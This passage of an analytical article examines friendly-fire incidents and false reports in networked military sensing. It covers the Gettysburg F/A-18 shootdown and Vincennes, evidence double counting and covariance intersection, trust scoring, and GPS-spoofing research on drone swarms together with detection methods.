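The crew of a German frigate had already made the same inference in the Red Sea in February 2024. They could not identify an American Reaper drone, decided it was a threat and fired two missiles at it. Both missed because of a technical fault aboard the frigate, according to The Maritime Executive.

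The Washington Times reports that Gettysburg's crew had "multiple data points" suggesting that the F/A-18s were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* says investigators blamed sailors at several levels for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. In this case, relying on the technology largely meant trusting a display with a missing label. Operators may learn to doubt a display that gives strange readings, but they have no reason to question a missing label unless they know it should be there.

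### Two missiles and five minutes

The jet that Gettysburg shot down was configured as a tanker and had recently refuelled the other jet. Its crew watched the cruiser launch a Standard Missile-2, a surface-to-air missile, and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone they had been searching for. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

The second jet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then another missile rising and turning towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle, but did not eject. After its motor burned out, the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and exploded in the sea.

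Accounts differ on why the missile missed, and the public evidence does not settle the question. AP (2025) reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times says that the missile deactivated. TWZ and Air Force Times, which follow the aircrew's testimony, report that it chased the jet and missed. Both versions could be true, since this type of missile depends on guidance from the ship and can miss if the ship withdraws it. If Gettysburg's crew did stop the missile, somebody aboard recognised the mistake within about a minute of the first shot, and the late correction saved two people.

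Elsewhere in the strike group, the first sign of serious trouble came at 11:25 p.m., the minute the firing began. The group's military lawyer noticed that an object previously identified as an enemy cruise missile now had "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces. The wrong identification had therefore reached the staff before the correct one replaced it. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

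For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch for the group's staff, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. Gettysburg fired both missiles within the first minute or so, so an order given after two or three minutes would have come too late for either jet. The delay mattered more for a third Super Hornet, which Gettysburg targeted but never fired on. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the crew held back because a check worked, a sailor spoke up or the crew had already realised what it had done.

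### Why the others did not stop it

Investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Given the public timeline, this conclusion is easier to accept for the second missile than for the first. The friendly tracks appeared on the staff's displays at about the time of the first launch, and a warning would have had to pass from the person who saw them to someone with authority, and then to the cruiser. The time to protect the first jet was earlier in the evening, when somebody could have told the new watch about the IFF fault or checked with the carrier which jets were still out.

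The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stepped in to stop the second shot. Martin told Task & Purpose that subordinate commanders have some freedom to act, but their superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. This freedom lets a cruiser's captain fire at a real missile without waiting for permission, but it also means that a superior who sees a mistake must intervene before the captain fires.

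Sailors were supposed to give one another "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a mistake plainly and persisting until somebody responds. They had been trained and certified in this, but sailors find it harder to contradict a ship they have rarely worked with, especially about aircraft, which its crew is supposed to understand best. The carrier and the cruiser had also been giving aircrews conflicting information. The carrier had a more accurate picture, but this could help the jets only if the cruiser's crew acted on it, and TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

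The jets' crews had the best evidence of their own identity, but they did not realise they were targets until the missile changed course. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the launch said there had been no warning. Radioing the approaching aircraft before firing would have tested the identification without relying on IFF or Link 16, but a crew that expects a missile may think it has no time to call. An uncrewed aircraft may also have nobody listening on that frequency, and it cannot itself alert the ship to the mistake.

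### The same flaw on other ships

Gettysburg was commissioned in 1991 and had recently come out of a nine-year modernisation, but a Navy official told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Navy found software problems in Aegis, the combat system that connects a warship's radar, displays and missiles. Since the shootdown, it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, close to the price of the lost jet, which Business Insider puts at roughly $60 million. The Navy has also started 15 initiatives to improve combat training.

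Ships in a strike group check one another, so if a cruiser fails to recognise a friendly jet, the crew of a destroyer a few miles away should catch the mistake. But if both ships run the same flawed software, they can make the same mistake, and their agreement that an aircraft is unknown may add as little evidence as the second Patriot battery's report did near Karbala.

Still, a shared flaw does not necessarily affect every ship at once. Gettysburg's IFF failures were intermittent, and the strike-group staff saw friendly tracks while the cruiser was firing. That difference between the displays was evidence of an error. A second ship with the same software can therefore help if crews compare their displays and treat a friendly identification on any of them as a reason to stop. They should not take another ship's silence as agreement, because its display may be missing the same identification.

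The carrier's list of aircraft still to land and a pilot's voice on the radio would be better checks, because neither depends on Aegis software. But they can also be wrong, as shown by the mistaken belief that all the jets had landed.

A flaw of this kind is hard to find from inside one ship, where the crew sees a breakdown, resets the equipment and carries on. Only someone comparing reports from many ships can see that they share a fault, and only if each crew reports even the breakdowns that go away on their own. The one advantage of common software is that a correction can go to every ship.

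### How much of the blame belongs to the captain

The investigators put most of the blame on Gettysburg's commanding officer. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him improve it, and that earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained him.

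The investigators faulted the captain largely because of what he could have known. His ship had repeatedly lost Link 16 and suffered IFF failures for weeks, and they concluded that he was able to understand and reduce both the equipment problems and his crew's lack of proficiency. A captain who knows his ship often fails to recognise friendly aircraft has good reason to ask the carrier before firing on an unknown one. His earlier call about the reassigned jets also suggests he knew the plan had changed.

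But some of the information that would have stopped him was on other people's screens. The IFF flaw was in software he did not write, and the Navy had not yet established that it affected the whole fleet. He also did not decide alone how seldom his ship trained with the carrier. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group from poor equipment and limited proficiency.

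The evidence supports the finding that the decision to fire was wrong, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that a better captain would have prevented the shooting. Another officer with the same blank labels, the same uninformed watch and the same belief that all the jets were down might well have fired too. It is difficult for outsiders to judge how to divide the blame because the Navy redacted many of the conclusions, including those on accountability. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Several accounts say the Navy "relieved" him, a word it uses for both dismissals and routine handovers, and The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour.

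### What an enemy intrusion would have changed

The published findings describe equipment faults and human error, and give no sign that anyone broke into Gettysburg's systems or altered its data. The cruiser therefore counts as a faulty node rather than a compromised one. Houthi missile and drone attacks also contributed by tiring the crew and leading it to expect more.

An adversary who corrupted the same data could have produced much the same result. If the attacker had deleted the PPLI messages from the cruiser's picture, or stopped the software from attaching IFF replies to tracks, the jets would have been labelled "unknown". The crew could then have identified them as hostile without the attacker having to fake a missile. Encryption makes friendly messages difficult to forge but does much less to prevent them from being blocked, and jamming alone might block enough of them to have this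 effect. Sailors used to frequent outages would probably have taken the loss of messages for another outage.

A deliberate attack would also be harder to correct. The helicopter landing, the watch change, the E-2D's radar trouble and the Houthi attack coincided by chance, while an attacker could wait for such a moment or time a raid to create one. Anyone who collected the reports of Gettysburg's faults would have had weeks of warning, but an intruder would try to leave no such record before the night of the attack.

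In a deliberate attack, the friendly tracks might have disappeared from the staff's displays as well. They remained because the fault was accidental and not aimed at every display. An attacker who understood the network would have a reason to remove them, or to add a false hostile label on several ships at once. Either would take far more access than disturbing one cruiser, and no public evidence shows that anyone has done it to a strike group.

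## False reports in a shared sensor picture

Software aboard Gettysburg failed to attach genuine friendly replies to the right tracks. In July 1988 the crew of another American cruiser, USS Vincennes, made the opposite mistake and matched a military IFF reply to a civilian aircraft. The aircraft's number in the shared picture also changed while the crew was deciding whether to fire. The cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Shooting down a civilian airliner is not friendly fire, but the investigation recorded in unusual detail how accurate data can be attached to the wrong object.

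### Two mismatches aboard USS Vincennes

The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found from the ship's recordings that the airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside its airway and sent only a civilian IFF code. About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire.

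The IFF mismatch came first. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF equipment accepted replies only from a limited area, which did not follow the selected aircraft and so stayed near Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, because the weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far. The operator saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14, but the ship's central computer never held that code for the airliner.

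The wrong label then spread mostly by voice. Another operator tagged the track "F-14" on a large display, and an officer reported an F-14 to the task-force commander in Bahrain. The commander agreed that Vincennes could fire if the aircraft kept coming, but told the ship to warn it first. He had no usable live data link to check the identification. Some of the crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), the frigate's captain thought so too, but he assumed that Vincennes had the better picture and did not pass on his view.

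The track-number confusion is less certain. At the time, ships exchanged tracks over Link 11, an older network than Link 16, and each ship numbered new tracks from its own block. Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474, while Sides reported it as 4131. The computer on Vincennes correctly matched the two reports to one aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. Dotterway says in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, that no alert told the operators about the change. By coincidence, another American ship then gave 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. A British ship joining the link added that track to the picture on Vincennes. When the airliner was about 20 nautical miles (37 km) away, the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, asked what 4474 was doing. Somebody typed in the number and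 read out the A-6's descent.

This account depends heavily on interviews with Rogers, who had given the order to fire, but the ship's recordings support part of it. In the minute the airliner passed the 20-mile mark, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the recordings never show the airliner above 385. The similar speeds suggest, but do not prove, that someone gave the captain the A-6's figures.

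The Department of Defense investigators offered simpler explanations for the reports of descent. One operator may have called out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have read the wrong figure from his screen. The investigators also concluded that no track crossover had occurred on Link 11, but their reason was that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This doesn't rule out Rogers's account, which concerns the reuse of 4474.

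Cox presents the number confusion as fact, but *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, treats it as possible, which fits the evidence better. The article argues that the system should at least have alerted operators when a number changed. It also reports that an engineer at RCA, the company that built the system, had pressed for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators in the middle of a battle had to compare altitude readings taken at different times.

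The track-number confusion can only partly explain the shot. At most, it accounts for the reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. About a minute before the operator selected the other 4474, Rogers had already announced that he meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The investigation lists sixteen reasons for his decision, including the aircraft's course towards the ship and its silence on the radio.

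General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal in the decision to fire, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The F-14 label came earlier and reached more people, so it probably did more harm, though Crowe believed the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft in much the same way.

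### How a report joins a track

To use another platform's report, a computer must first place the report on a common map, which requires the sender's position and heading. If a ship's heading reference is off by one degree, an aircraft it reports at 100 kilometres appears about 1.7 kilometres to one side, and other ships may then show that one aircraft as two.

The computer next predicts where each existing track should be at the time of the report and looks for one close enough to match. The allowed distance depends on the expected errors of both the track and the report. If a track matches, the computer shifts it towards the reported position. Otherwise, it starts a new track. Matching is easy when aircraft are far apart. But suppose two jets fly 300 metres apart and the radar's expected error is 200 metres along the line between them. Even if the computer predicts both positions perfectly,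 about 23 per cent of the reports on one jet will fall closer to the other.

A false report can do damage in three ways. A wrong position moves a real track or creates a track for an aircraft that does not exist. A wrong identity changes what people are allowed to do to the object, even though its track stays in place. A wrong match assigns a report to the wrong object. This can happen even when the report is accurate, as on Vincennes, where the radar data on both aircraft were correct.

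Wrong matches also last longer than wrong measurements. The next good radar report can move a displaced track back towards the aircraft, but computers usually store an identity with the track and keep it until new evidence changes it. If a friendly and a hostile jet cross paths and the computer swaps their tracks, each jet gets the other's label. Every later position report then makes the mislabelled track look more reliable.

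A compromised node could do the most harm by misreporting an aircraft's identity, because several radars can check its position, but often only one or two sources have information on who it belongs to.

### One report counted three times

Even a correct match can mislead if the computer counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose that one unidentified aircraft in ten is hostile, so the prior odds of hostile to friendly are 1 to 9. A sensor then gives a report that is four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is friendly. The computer multiplies the odds by four:

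1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

Most commanders would want to know more before firing. Now suppose that the report reaches a ship by three routes: directly from the sensor, through a radar aircraft that relays it, and inside a track that a third ship has already fused. If the computer takes these for three independent reports, it multiplies by four three times:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a probability of 64/73, or about 88 per cent.

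Nobody has learned anything new about the aircraft. The network would supply three corroborating reports, so a compromised node would not need to fake them. To reach 88 per cent with a single report, the node would have to send evidence sixteen times as strong, which might look suspicious.

The problem is worse when reports travel in loops. One ship sends an estimate to another, which merges it with its own and sends back the result. If the first ship treats the reply as new evidence, its confidence rises with each exchange. Counting the original report five times would bring the probability to about 99 per cent. Repeated counting of friendly evidence can likewise lead a network to classify an incoming missile as friendly.

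Link 16 reduces this danger by having only one member report each object. Another remedy is to give every original report a serial number that stays with it as it is relayed and merged, so that computers can discard copies. Sending these numbers takes radio capacity, and a fused track may contain hundreds of reports, each with its own number.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article, proposes that displays show when sensors last updated and which coalition sources contributed to an identification. This would help only if the display also showed when those sources had a common origin. Otherwise, three countries listed beside a hostile identification would look like they agreed independently, even if two of them had only repeated the third's report.

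### What covariance intersection gives up

Double counting also makes positions look more exact than they are. The usual way to combine two independent estimates with variances *A* and *B* (the squares of their expected errors) is to add their precisions:

1/*P* = 1/*A* + 1/*B*,

where *P* is the variance of the result. Two independent radars with expected errors of 100 metres give a combined error of about 71 metres. If the second estimate is just a copy of the first, the real error is still 100 metres, though the computer claims 71. With three copies it claims 58. It may then reject later, correct reports because they lie too far from a track it believes to be accurate.

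Covariance intersection avoids this without knowing which estimates share data. A covariance is the several-dimensional version of a variance, and it describes how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together. The method gives the estimates weights that add up to one:

1/*P* = *w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*B*, with *w* between 0 and 1.

It weights the two positions in the same way. Two copies with errors of 100 metres now produce a result with a claimed error of 100 metres, whatever the value of *w*. If neither input's error is understated, the result's error won't be either, however much information the inputs share.

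Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates really are independent. Combining two independent radar estimates, each accurate to 100 metres, could have given 71 metres, but covariance intersection still gives 100. The loss in metres is smaller when the sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one ship measures an aircraft's east–west position to within 10 metres and its north–south position to within 100, and a second ship, viewing it from the side, does the reverse. If their errors are independent, the usual method gives about 10 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 14, which is about 40 per cent worse than the ideal but much better overall than either ship's estimate alone.

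The same idea works for identity. If the computer gives each of the three reports in the earlier example a weight of one third, their combined effect is a single factor of four, and the probability stays at 31 per cent. This happens even if the reports came from three independent sensors and justified 88 per cent, so a ship using this rule would be slower to recognise a real attack.

Covariance intersection protects against repeated evidence, but it depends on every node reporting its errors accurately and gives no protection against a node that understates them. Programs usually choose the weights that make the stated error of the combined estimate as small as possible. In the earlier fusion example, a node that was 500 metres off but reported an error of 10 metres got about 98 per cent of the weight against two radars that reported their errors correctly. Covariance intersection, applied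 to one coordinate, gives that node all the weight.

### Weighting reports by trust

Recent work tries to estimate how trustworthy a node is from its behaviour. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes a multi-agent trust estimator that scores both nodes and tracks from 0 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust). A node's score depends on whether its data agree with physical laws and with what trusted nodes report. A node can also be "untrusted", meaning there are no grounds yet for either trust or distrust.

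Separate scores for nodes and tracks are useful because a good node can send a bad track. The radar on Vincennes was working very well, so a low score for the whole ship would have discarded accurate data. A low score for only the F-14 identification, which conflicted with the IFF code that both Vincennes and Sides were receiving, would have flagged the error and kept the radar data. In the scheme, node scores help find the source of misinformation, and track scores help prevent bad decisions based on it.

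A false report may do harm even when its sender has a low trust score. Suppose a simple program in the three-sensor example multiplies each report's weight by its sender's trust score. If the honest radars score 1 and the false node scores 0.1, the false report still gets 83 per cent of the weight and moves the position by more than 400 metres. At a score of 0.01, it still gets a third of the weight. Limiting the accuracy that any node can claim would help more here than modestly lowering its trust score. The program could also discard extreme values.

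Scoring nodes on their past reports can also delay the detection of a node that starts sending false ones. Under a rule that starts each node's score at 0.5 and then tracks its share of correct reports, a node with 98 correct reports scores 0.99 and must send 99 false ones before its score drops below 0.5. At one report every ten seconds, that takes more than sixteen minutes, over twice as long as the whole Vincennes engagement. A rule that discounts old reports reacts faster, but then a brief fault can exclude an honest ship's reports when the other ships need them.

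Judging nodes by their agreement with trusted nodes is also circular. If several compromised nodes support one another, or an honest majority shares a faulty input, the node that is right will lose trust. A program should therefore count a missing detection as disagreement only if the sensor could have detected the object. If a radar aircraft reports a low-flying missile below a ship's radar horizon, the ship's failure to detect it is not evidence against the report.

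Work on drones combines trust scores with other safeguards. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) proposes coordination rules that keep stale or conflicting evidence out of the fusion process and let people trace each mission back to the observations behind it. Its survey of related work describes SHIELD, a system that combines changing levels of trust between drones with a measure of uncertainty, responses to intrusion and requests for human help. SHIELD's developers tested it against several kinds of attack in simulated swarms. The survey also covers a proposal by Lassfolk and Kari for using digital certificates to admit drones from different countries to one swarm. A certificate can show which drone sent a report, but not whether the drone's sensor was right or whether someone had captured the drone.

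Earlier tests on real aircraft dealt with a milder problem. In *To Fuse or Not to Fuse*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2023) had a flying robot choose which of its own position sensors to trust as it moved between indoors and outdoors and inspected a bridge. This gave more accurate and more robust results than always fusing all of them. Satellite positioning can fail badly near a bridge, but unlike an adversary, it does not adapt to evade detection.

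### From shared perception on the road to military networks

Researchers who work on self-driving cars have studied false reports in collaborative perception, where cars send one another raw sensor measurements, features that a neural network has extracted from them, or finished lists of objects. This sharing lets a car react to a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry. But a compromised car can fabricate an obstacle and make others brake, or remove a real one from the shared data and let them drive on towards it.

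The type of data the cars exchange affects how much one car can distort the shared picture. If each car sends a list of objects and the receiver keeps everything on any list, a car sending false data can add objects but can hide only those that no other car detects. If the cars merge raw measurements or features before the software looks for objects, false data can also weaken the evidence from other cars. Lists are also easier to check, because each entry places an object at a definite location.

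Most attack experiments of this kind use driving simulators or recorded sensor data, where researchers can replay the same junction with and without the false object. They usually count an attack as successful if the victim's software reports a nonexistent object or misses a real one. Such an error may not lead to a collision, because the car's own sensors or its driver may still prevent one.

Detection rates also need careful interpretation, because false messages are rare. Suppose one message in a thousand is false, and a detector catches 90 per cent of false messages but also flags 3 per cent of true ones. Only about 3 per cent of its alarms will be correct, and soldiers will soon start ignoring them.

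Military networks share the basic weakness that a node with valid credentials can send false data. Their encryption keeps out most strangers, whereas anyone can buy a car that holds valid credentials. But encryption does not help once an adversary has captured a drone or altered a radar's software, and members of a closed network may check one another's reports less.

The best defence against false reports among cars that share sensor data is to check each report against another car's sensors, but this works less well in military networks. Cars at a junction are tens of metres apart and often see the same patch of road, so one of them can contradict a false obstacle. When a radar aircraft reports a low missile beyond the ships' horizon, none of the ships' radars can check the report. A false aircraft, however, has to keep moving plausibly for minutes, so other sensors have more chances to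 contradict it if any of them can see that part of the sky.

The adversary is also different, because a state can study a network for months and jam the link that would carry a contradicting report. It can also launch a real raid at the same time, so that a false track appears among true ones.

A self-driving car can usually slow down when its sensor data is uncertain, and an unnecessary stop is seldom fatal. A ship's crew has no equally safe choice, because holding fire protects a friendly jet but may lose the ship if the track is a missile. When trust in a report falls, military software therefore has to show the crew that the track is doubtful and why, while there is still time to get other evidence, rather than simply drop the report.

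## Drone swarms with one falsely located member

Drones in a swarm adjust their course many times a second using the positions their neighbours report. A false position in one drone can therefore move another before anyone has seen the error, whereas a ship's crew can examine a doubtful track before acting on it. In simulations, a 5-metre error in one drone's position was enough to crash a different drone.

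### How the drones steer

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their flight by exchanging data. In a distributed swarm, each drone works out its own commands, so there is no central computer whose failure would stop them all. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, describe a loop of four steps that every drone repeats throughout the flight:

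1. It reads its sensors, including its GPS receiver, to find its own position and velocity.
2. It sends these to the other drones by radio and receives theirs.
3. It calculates how far away its neighbours are and how they are moving relative to it.
4. It turns the result into a command for its own flight.

Each drone's velocity command is the sum of three velocities. One points towards the destination, another pushes the drone away from obstacles and neighbours that are too close, and the third keeps the formation together by pulling the drone towards neighbours that seem too far away. These velocities often conflict, so designers give each one a weight, usually tuned for normal conditions in which every reported position is roughly right. No step in the control loop checks whether a neighbour's reported position is correct.

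### A false position in one drone, a crash in another

Yao and colleagues simulated five drones on a delivery flight with an obstacle in the way. Without an attack, drone 5, which was heading straight for the obstacle, swerved around it, and the other drones also got past. In the attack, false GPS signals shifted the position that drone 4 computed for itself. Drone 4 steered by this false position and broadcast it to the others. The gap between drones 4 and 5 then appeared too wide, so drone 5's software steered it more strongly towards drone 4. This outweighed the command to avoid the obstacle, and drone 5 flew into it.

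In an invented example, obstacle avoidance pushes drone 5 to the right at 1.5 metres a second, while the formation rule pulls it to the left at 0.1 metres a second for every metre that drone 4 appears too far away. If drone 4 really is 5 metres too far away, the pull is 0.5 metres a second, and drone 5 still moves right at 1 metre a second. If a false location makes drone 4 appear another 10 metres away, the pull rises to 1.5 metres a second. The two commands then cancel out, and drone 5 flies straight ahead into the obstacle.

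An investigator who recovered the wreck would find that its GPS receiver had worked and its software had run as designed. Drone 4 would not have hit anything. To trace the crash to drone 4, the investigator would need a log of the positions that drone 5 had received and independent evidence of where drone 4 had been. Comparing the messages that different drones received would not help, because drone 4 sent the same false position to all of them. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that consensus rules designed to catch a member that sends conflicting values would miss the attack.

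Checks on each drone's own GPS would probably miss it too. Ordinary GPS errors can reach several metres, so most spoofing detectors for single drones ignore shifts of less than 10 metres. This limit suits a drone flying alone, because a stricter one would cause many false alarms and an error that small seldom endangers the drone. But in a swarm, the same error also changes the commands of the drone's neighbours.

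### What the success rates measure

To find out how common this weakness is, Yao and colleagues wrote two programs that search for it by fuzzing, which means testing a system with many inputs to find ones that make it fail. Only one drone in each simulated swarm received false positions. They assumed the attacker could not read or alter the drones' messages, but knew their route, their control algorithm and the location of the obstacle.

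Yao and colleagues tested two published control algorithms. The Vicsek algorithm, which other researchers have flown on 30 real drones, prioritises keeping formation, while the Olfati-Saber algorithm prioritises avoiding collisions. They ran 100 missions for each combination of algorithm, swarm size (5, 10 or 15 drones) and false shift (5 or 10 metres). Without an attack, no drone crashed in any mission. A search succeeded if it made a drone other than the spoofed one crash or stop making progress.

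The first program ranks the drones by how strongly they influence the others, then adjusts the attack step by step to bring a second drone closer to the obstacle. It succeeded in 48.8 per cent of missions on average with the Vicsek algorithm, ranging from 21 per cent for five drones and a 5-metre shift to 74 per cent for 15 drones and a 10-metre shift. It found no successful attacks with the Olfati-Saber algorithm.

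The second program compares a mission without an attack to one with the strongest attack allowed. If a drone passes an obstacle on the left in one and on the right in the other, an attack of intermediate strength should make it hit the obstacle, so the program searches that range. It found such an attack in 60.2 per cent of missions with the Vicsek algorithm and 86.5 per cent with the Olfati-Saber algorithm. The first program's zero was therefore a failure of its search and not evidence that the algorithm was safe. This matters when such a tool is used to approve a swarm, because the first program reports a mission as resilient whenever it finds no weakness.

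Giving priority to collision avoidance changed what the drones hit but did not prevent crashes. In the Olfati-Saber swarms, the drones hit one another. In one case, the false position drew a drone towards an obstacle, where it got stuck among its neighbours. Another drone then flew into it, so the error reached the second drone through the behaviour of the first.

A rate of 60.2 per cent means that in about 60 missions out of 100, the program found at least one attack that worked, after trying many on a mission that it could replay exactly. None of these percentages is the chance that an attack in the field would succeed, because a real attacker would probably get one attempt, in wind, without knowing the swarm's exact starting positions. Yao and colleagues also tested a program that chose both the drones and the attack at random, and it too could try repeatedly. With five drones and a 10-metre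 shift, it succeeded in 8 per cent of missions, compared with 49 per cent for their first program.

Larger swarms had higher rates. With the second program, the Vicsek algorithm and a 5-metre shift, the rate rose from 28 per cent for five drones to 83 per cent for 15. Yao and colleagues attribute this to crowding, but a larger swarm also gives the program more combinations to try. There are 20 ways to choose one drone to spoof and another to crash in a swarm of five, and 210 in a swarm of 15. If every pair had the same small, independent chance of being vulnerable, the extra pairs alone would raise the rate from 28 per cent to about 97 per cent. An attacker therefore has more options against a large swarm, but the results do not show that each drone in it is in greater danger.

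The simulations left out wind and other natural disturbances and used only one obstacle layout for each algorithm. Both algorithms relied on GPS alone to avoid collisions. A drone with a camera or a rangefinder might have detected the obstacle in time, and Yao and colleagues recommend checking GPS against other sensors.

### When the whole formation shifts together

Drones in a swarm can also check one another's positions by using radio to measure the distances between them. If a measured distance doesn't match the distance between the reported positions, at least one position is wrong. This check would probably expose the attack on drone 4. Suppose two drones are 30 metres apart, false signals shift one drone's reported position by 5 metres, and the radio measures distance to within about 10 centimetres. A shift along the line between the drones changes the distance between their reported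 positions by 5 metres. A shift at right angles to that line changes it by about 40 centimetres, which is still about four times the expected error.

The check also works against a single transmitter that spoofs the whole swarm, because all the drones then compute nearly the same position. It fails if every position shifts by the same amount. If two drones at positions *x*₁ and *x*₂ both receive a false shift *s*, the difference between their reported positions is

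(*x*₁ + *s*) − (*x*₂ + *s*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

If spoofing shifts every drone's position by the same amount, the shift cancels out when the drones compare positions, so they still agree with one another although all of them are wrong. Park and Yoo call this a structural blind spot in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026). (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar satellite systems, and a UAV is a drone.) Isolating one drone would not help, because this is a common-cause failure that affects them all.

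Another research group has already built a prototype of an attack close to this one, GNSS-WASP, and tested it on commercial receivers. It uses a separate transmitter to imitate each satellite. A second paper by Park and Yoo (2026), *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, shows how a swarm could detect such an attack. Their method relies on the transmitters being a few kilometres away, while real satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away.

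A radio signal spreads out as a sphere. By the time a satellite's signal reaches the swarm, the sphere is so large that its surface is practically flat across the formation. The surface of a signal from a nearby transmitter is still slightly curved, so it reaches the drones at the edge later than those in the middle. For a transmitter at distance *d* from the centre, a drone a distance *q* to the side is farther from the transmitter by about

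√(*d*² + *q*²) − *d* ≈ *q*²/(2*d*).

In a swarm 90 metres wide, a drone at the edge is about 20 centimetres farther than the centre from a transmitter 5 kilometres away. For a real satellite, the difference is less than a millimetre. An attacker can delay a transmitter's signal, but the delay is the same for every drone, so it doesn't remove the difference between them.

In the main simulations, each receiver's distance measurements had a typical error of 30 centimetres, so a single reading could not reveal a 20-centimetre difference. The test therefore combines readings from all the drones and satellites over ten seconds. It removes errors that could come from the drones' clocks or the attacker's delays, then checks whether the remaining differences match the pattern of a nearby transmitter. A turn provides more evidence because drones in different parts of the formation move at different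 velocities, and the Doppler effect then produces a recognisable pattern in the frequencies they receive from a nearby transmitter.

Park and Yoo tested this in simulations with real satellite orbits, 16 drones and transmitters 5 kilometres away. In straight flight, the swarm detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second windows, depending on the positions of the satellites. In a turn, ordinary receivers detected it in 47 to 86 per cent of windows, and receivers that measured frequency very precisely detected it in all of them. The defence that GNSS-WASP's designers had proposed detected it in at most 5 per cent. The test's threshold allows about one false alarm in 512 windows, or one every 85 minutes if the windows run without gaps.

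Missing one window may not matter much, because the swarm can repeat the test. When the false shift grew slowly and the swarm tested every second, it detected the attack within a minute in at least 96 per cent of trials. But most of these results assume that each receiver's errors vary randomly from one reading to the next. Real errors may last for several seconds and resemble the pattern that indicates an attack. With simulated errors that lasted two seconds or more, the detection rate in straight flight fell to between 0 and 12 per cent per window. The test still detected the attack every time when the swarm turned and had precise receivers, so Park and Yoo recommend turning during the test if such errors are expected.

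The researchers flew no drones and transmitted no signals, and their simulations left out reflections from the ground and buildings. They also assumed that the attacker could not interfere with the radio links inside the swarm. Since one drone runs the test for all the others, an adversary who had altered its software could presumably suppress the alarm. The test would also miss an attack that shifted every drone's apparent position by exactly the same amount, although this would require transmitters as far away as the satellites.

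After a correct alarm, the swarm still needs a way to find its position without satellite signals, such as matching camera images of the ground below to a map. Without one, the operators know only that they should not trust the swarm's position, and they have to decide what it should do next.

### How a displaced swarm could cause friendly fire

These simulations all ended in a collision or an alarm, and none involved weapons or friendly units. A position error would most likely lead to an attack on friendly troops through a target report. A drone that detects a vehicle usually measures the vehicle's position relative to itself and adds this to its own position. If false signals have shifted the swarm's calculated position one kilometre to the east, it will report every target one kilometre too far east.

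The drones would agree on the wrong coordinates, which could make the location look well established. For this to lead to friendly fire, friendly troops would have to be near the false location, and the shooter would have to fire without looking at it, as the bomber crew did near Kandahar. Any check against known friendly positions would also have to fail, perhaps because the troops had not reported theirs or because the same spoofing had shifted the reported positions. Finally, the swarm would have to fail to warn the shooter in time.

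Air-defence crews could also fire on the displaced drones, mistaking them for an enemy attack if they appear where nobody expects friendly aircraft. This kind of friendly fire requires fewer failures and usually destroys drones rather than killing people.

### Stray drones shot down by their own side or its allies

The drones in the known cases from 2025 and 2026 were not reported to be flying as coordinated swarms, and no case combines proven spoofing with a mistaken attack by the drone's own side. The closest case occurred in eastern Ukraine in January 2026, when a Ukrainian crew shot down a Switchblade 600, an American-made attack drone that another Ukrainian team had launched at a Russian target.

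Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, reconstructed the incident after speaking to the crew. According to Focus.ua's *Пилоты сбивают дипстрайки*, the launch team had given proper notice of the flight, but a widely used monitoring system marked the Switchblade as hostile. Ukrainian jammers then cut its control link. It returned to a fallback point and circled there to restore contact, but the jamming continued. The crew of an interceptor drone destroyed it because it was labelled hostile, seemed to behave like an enemy and looked much like a Russian V2U drone.

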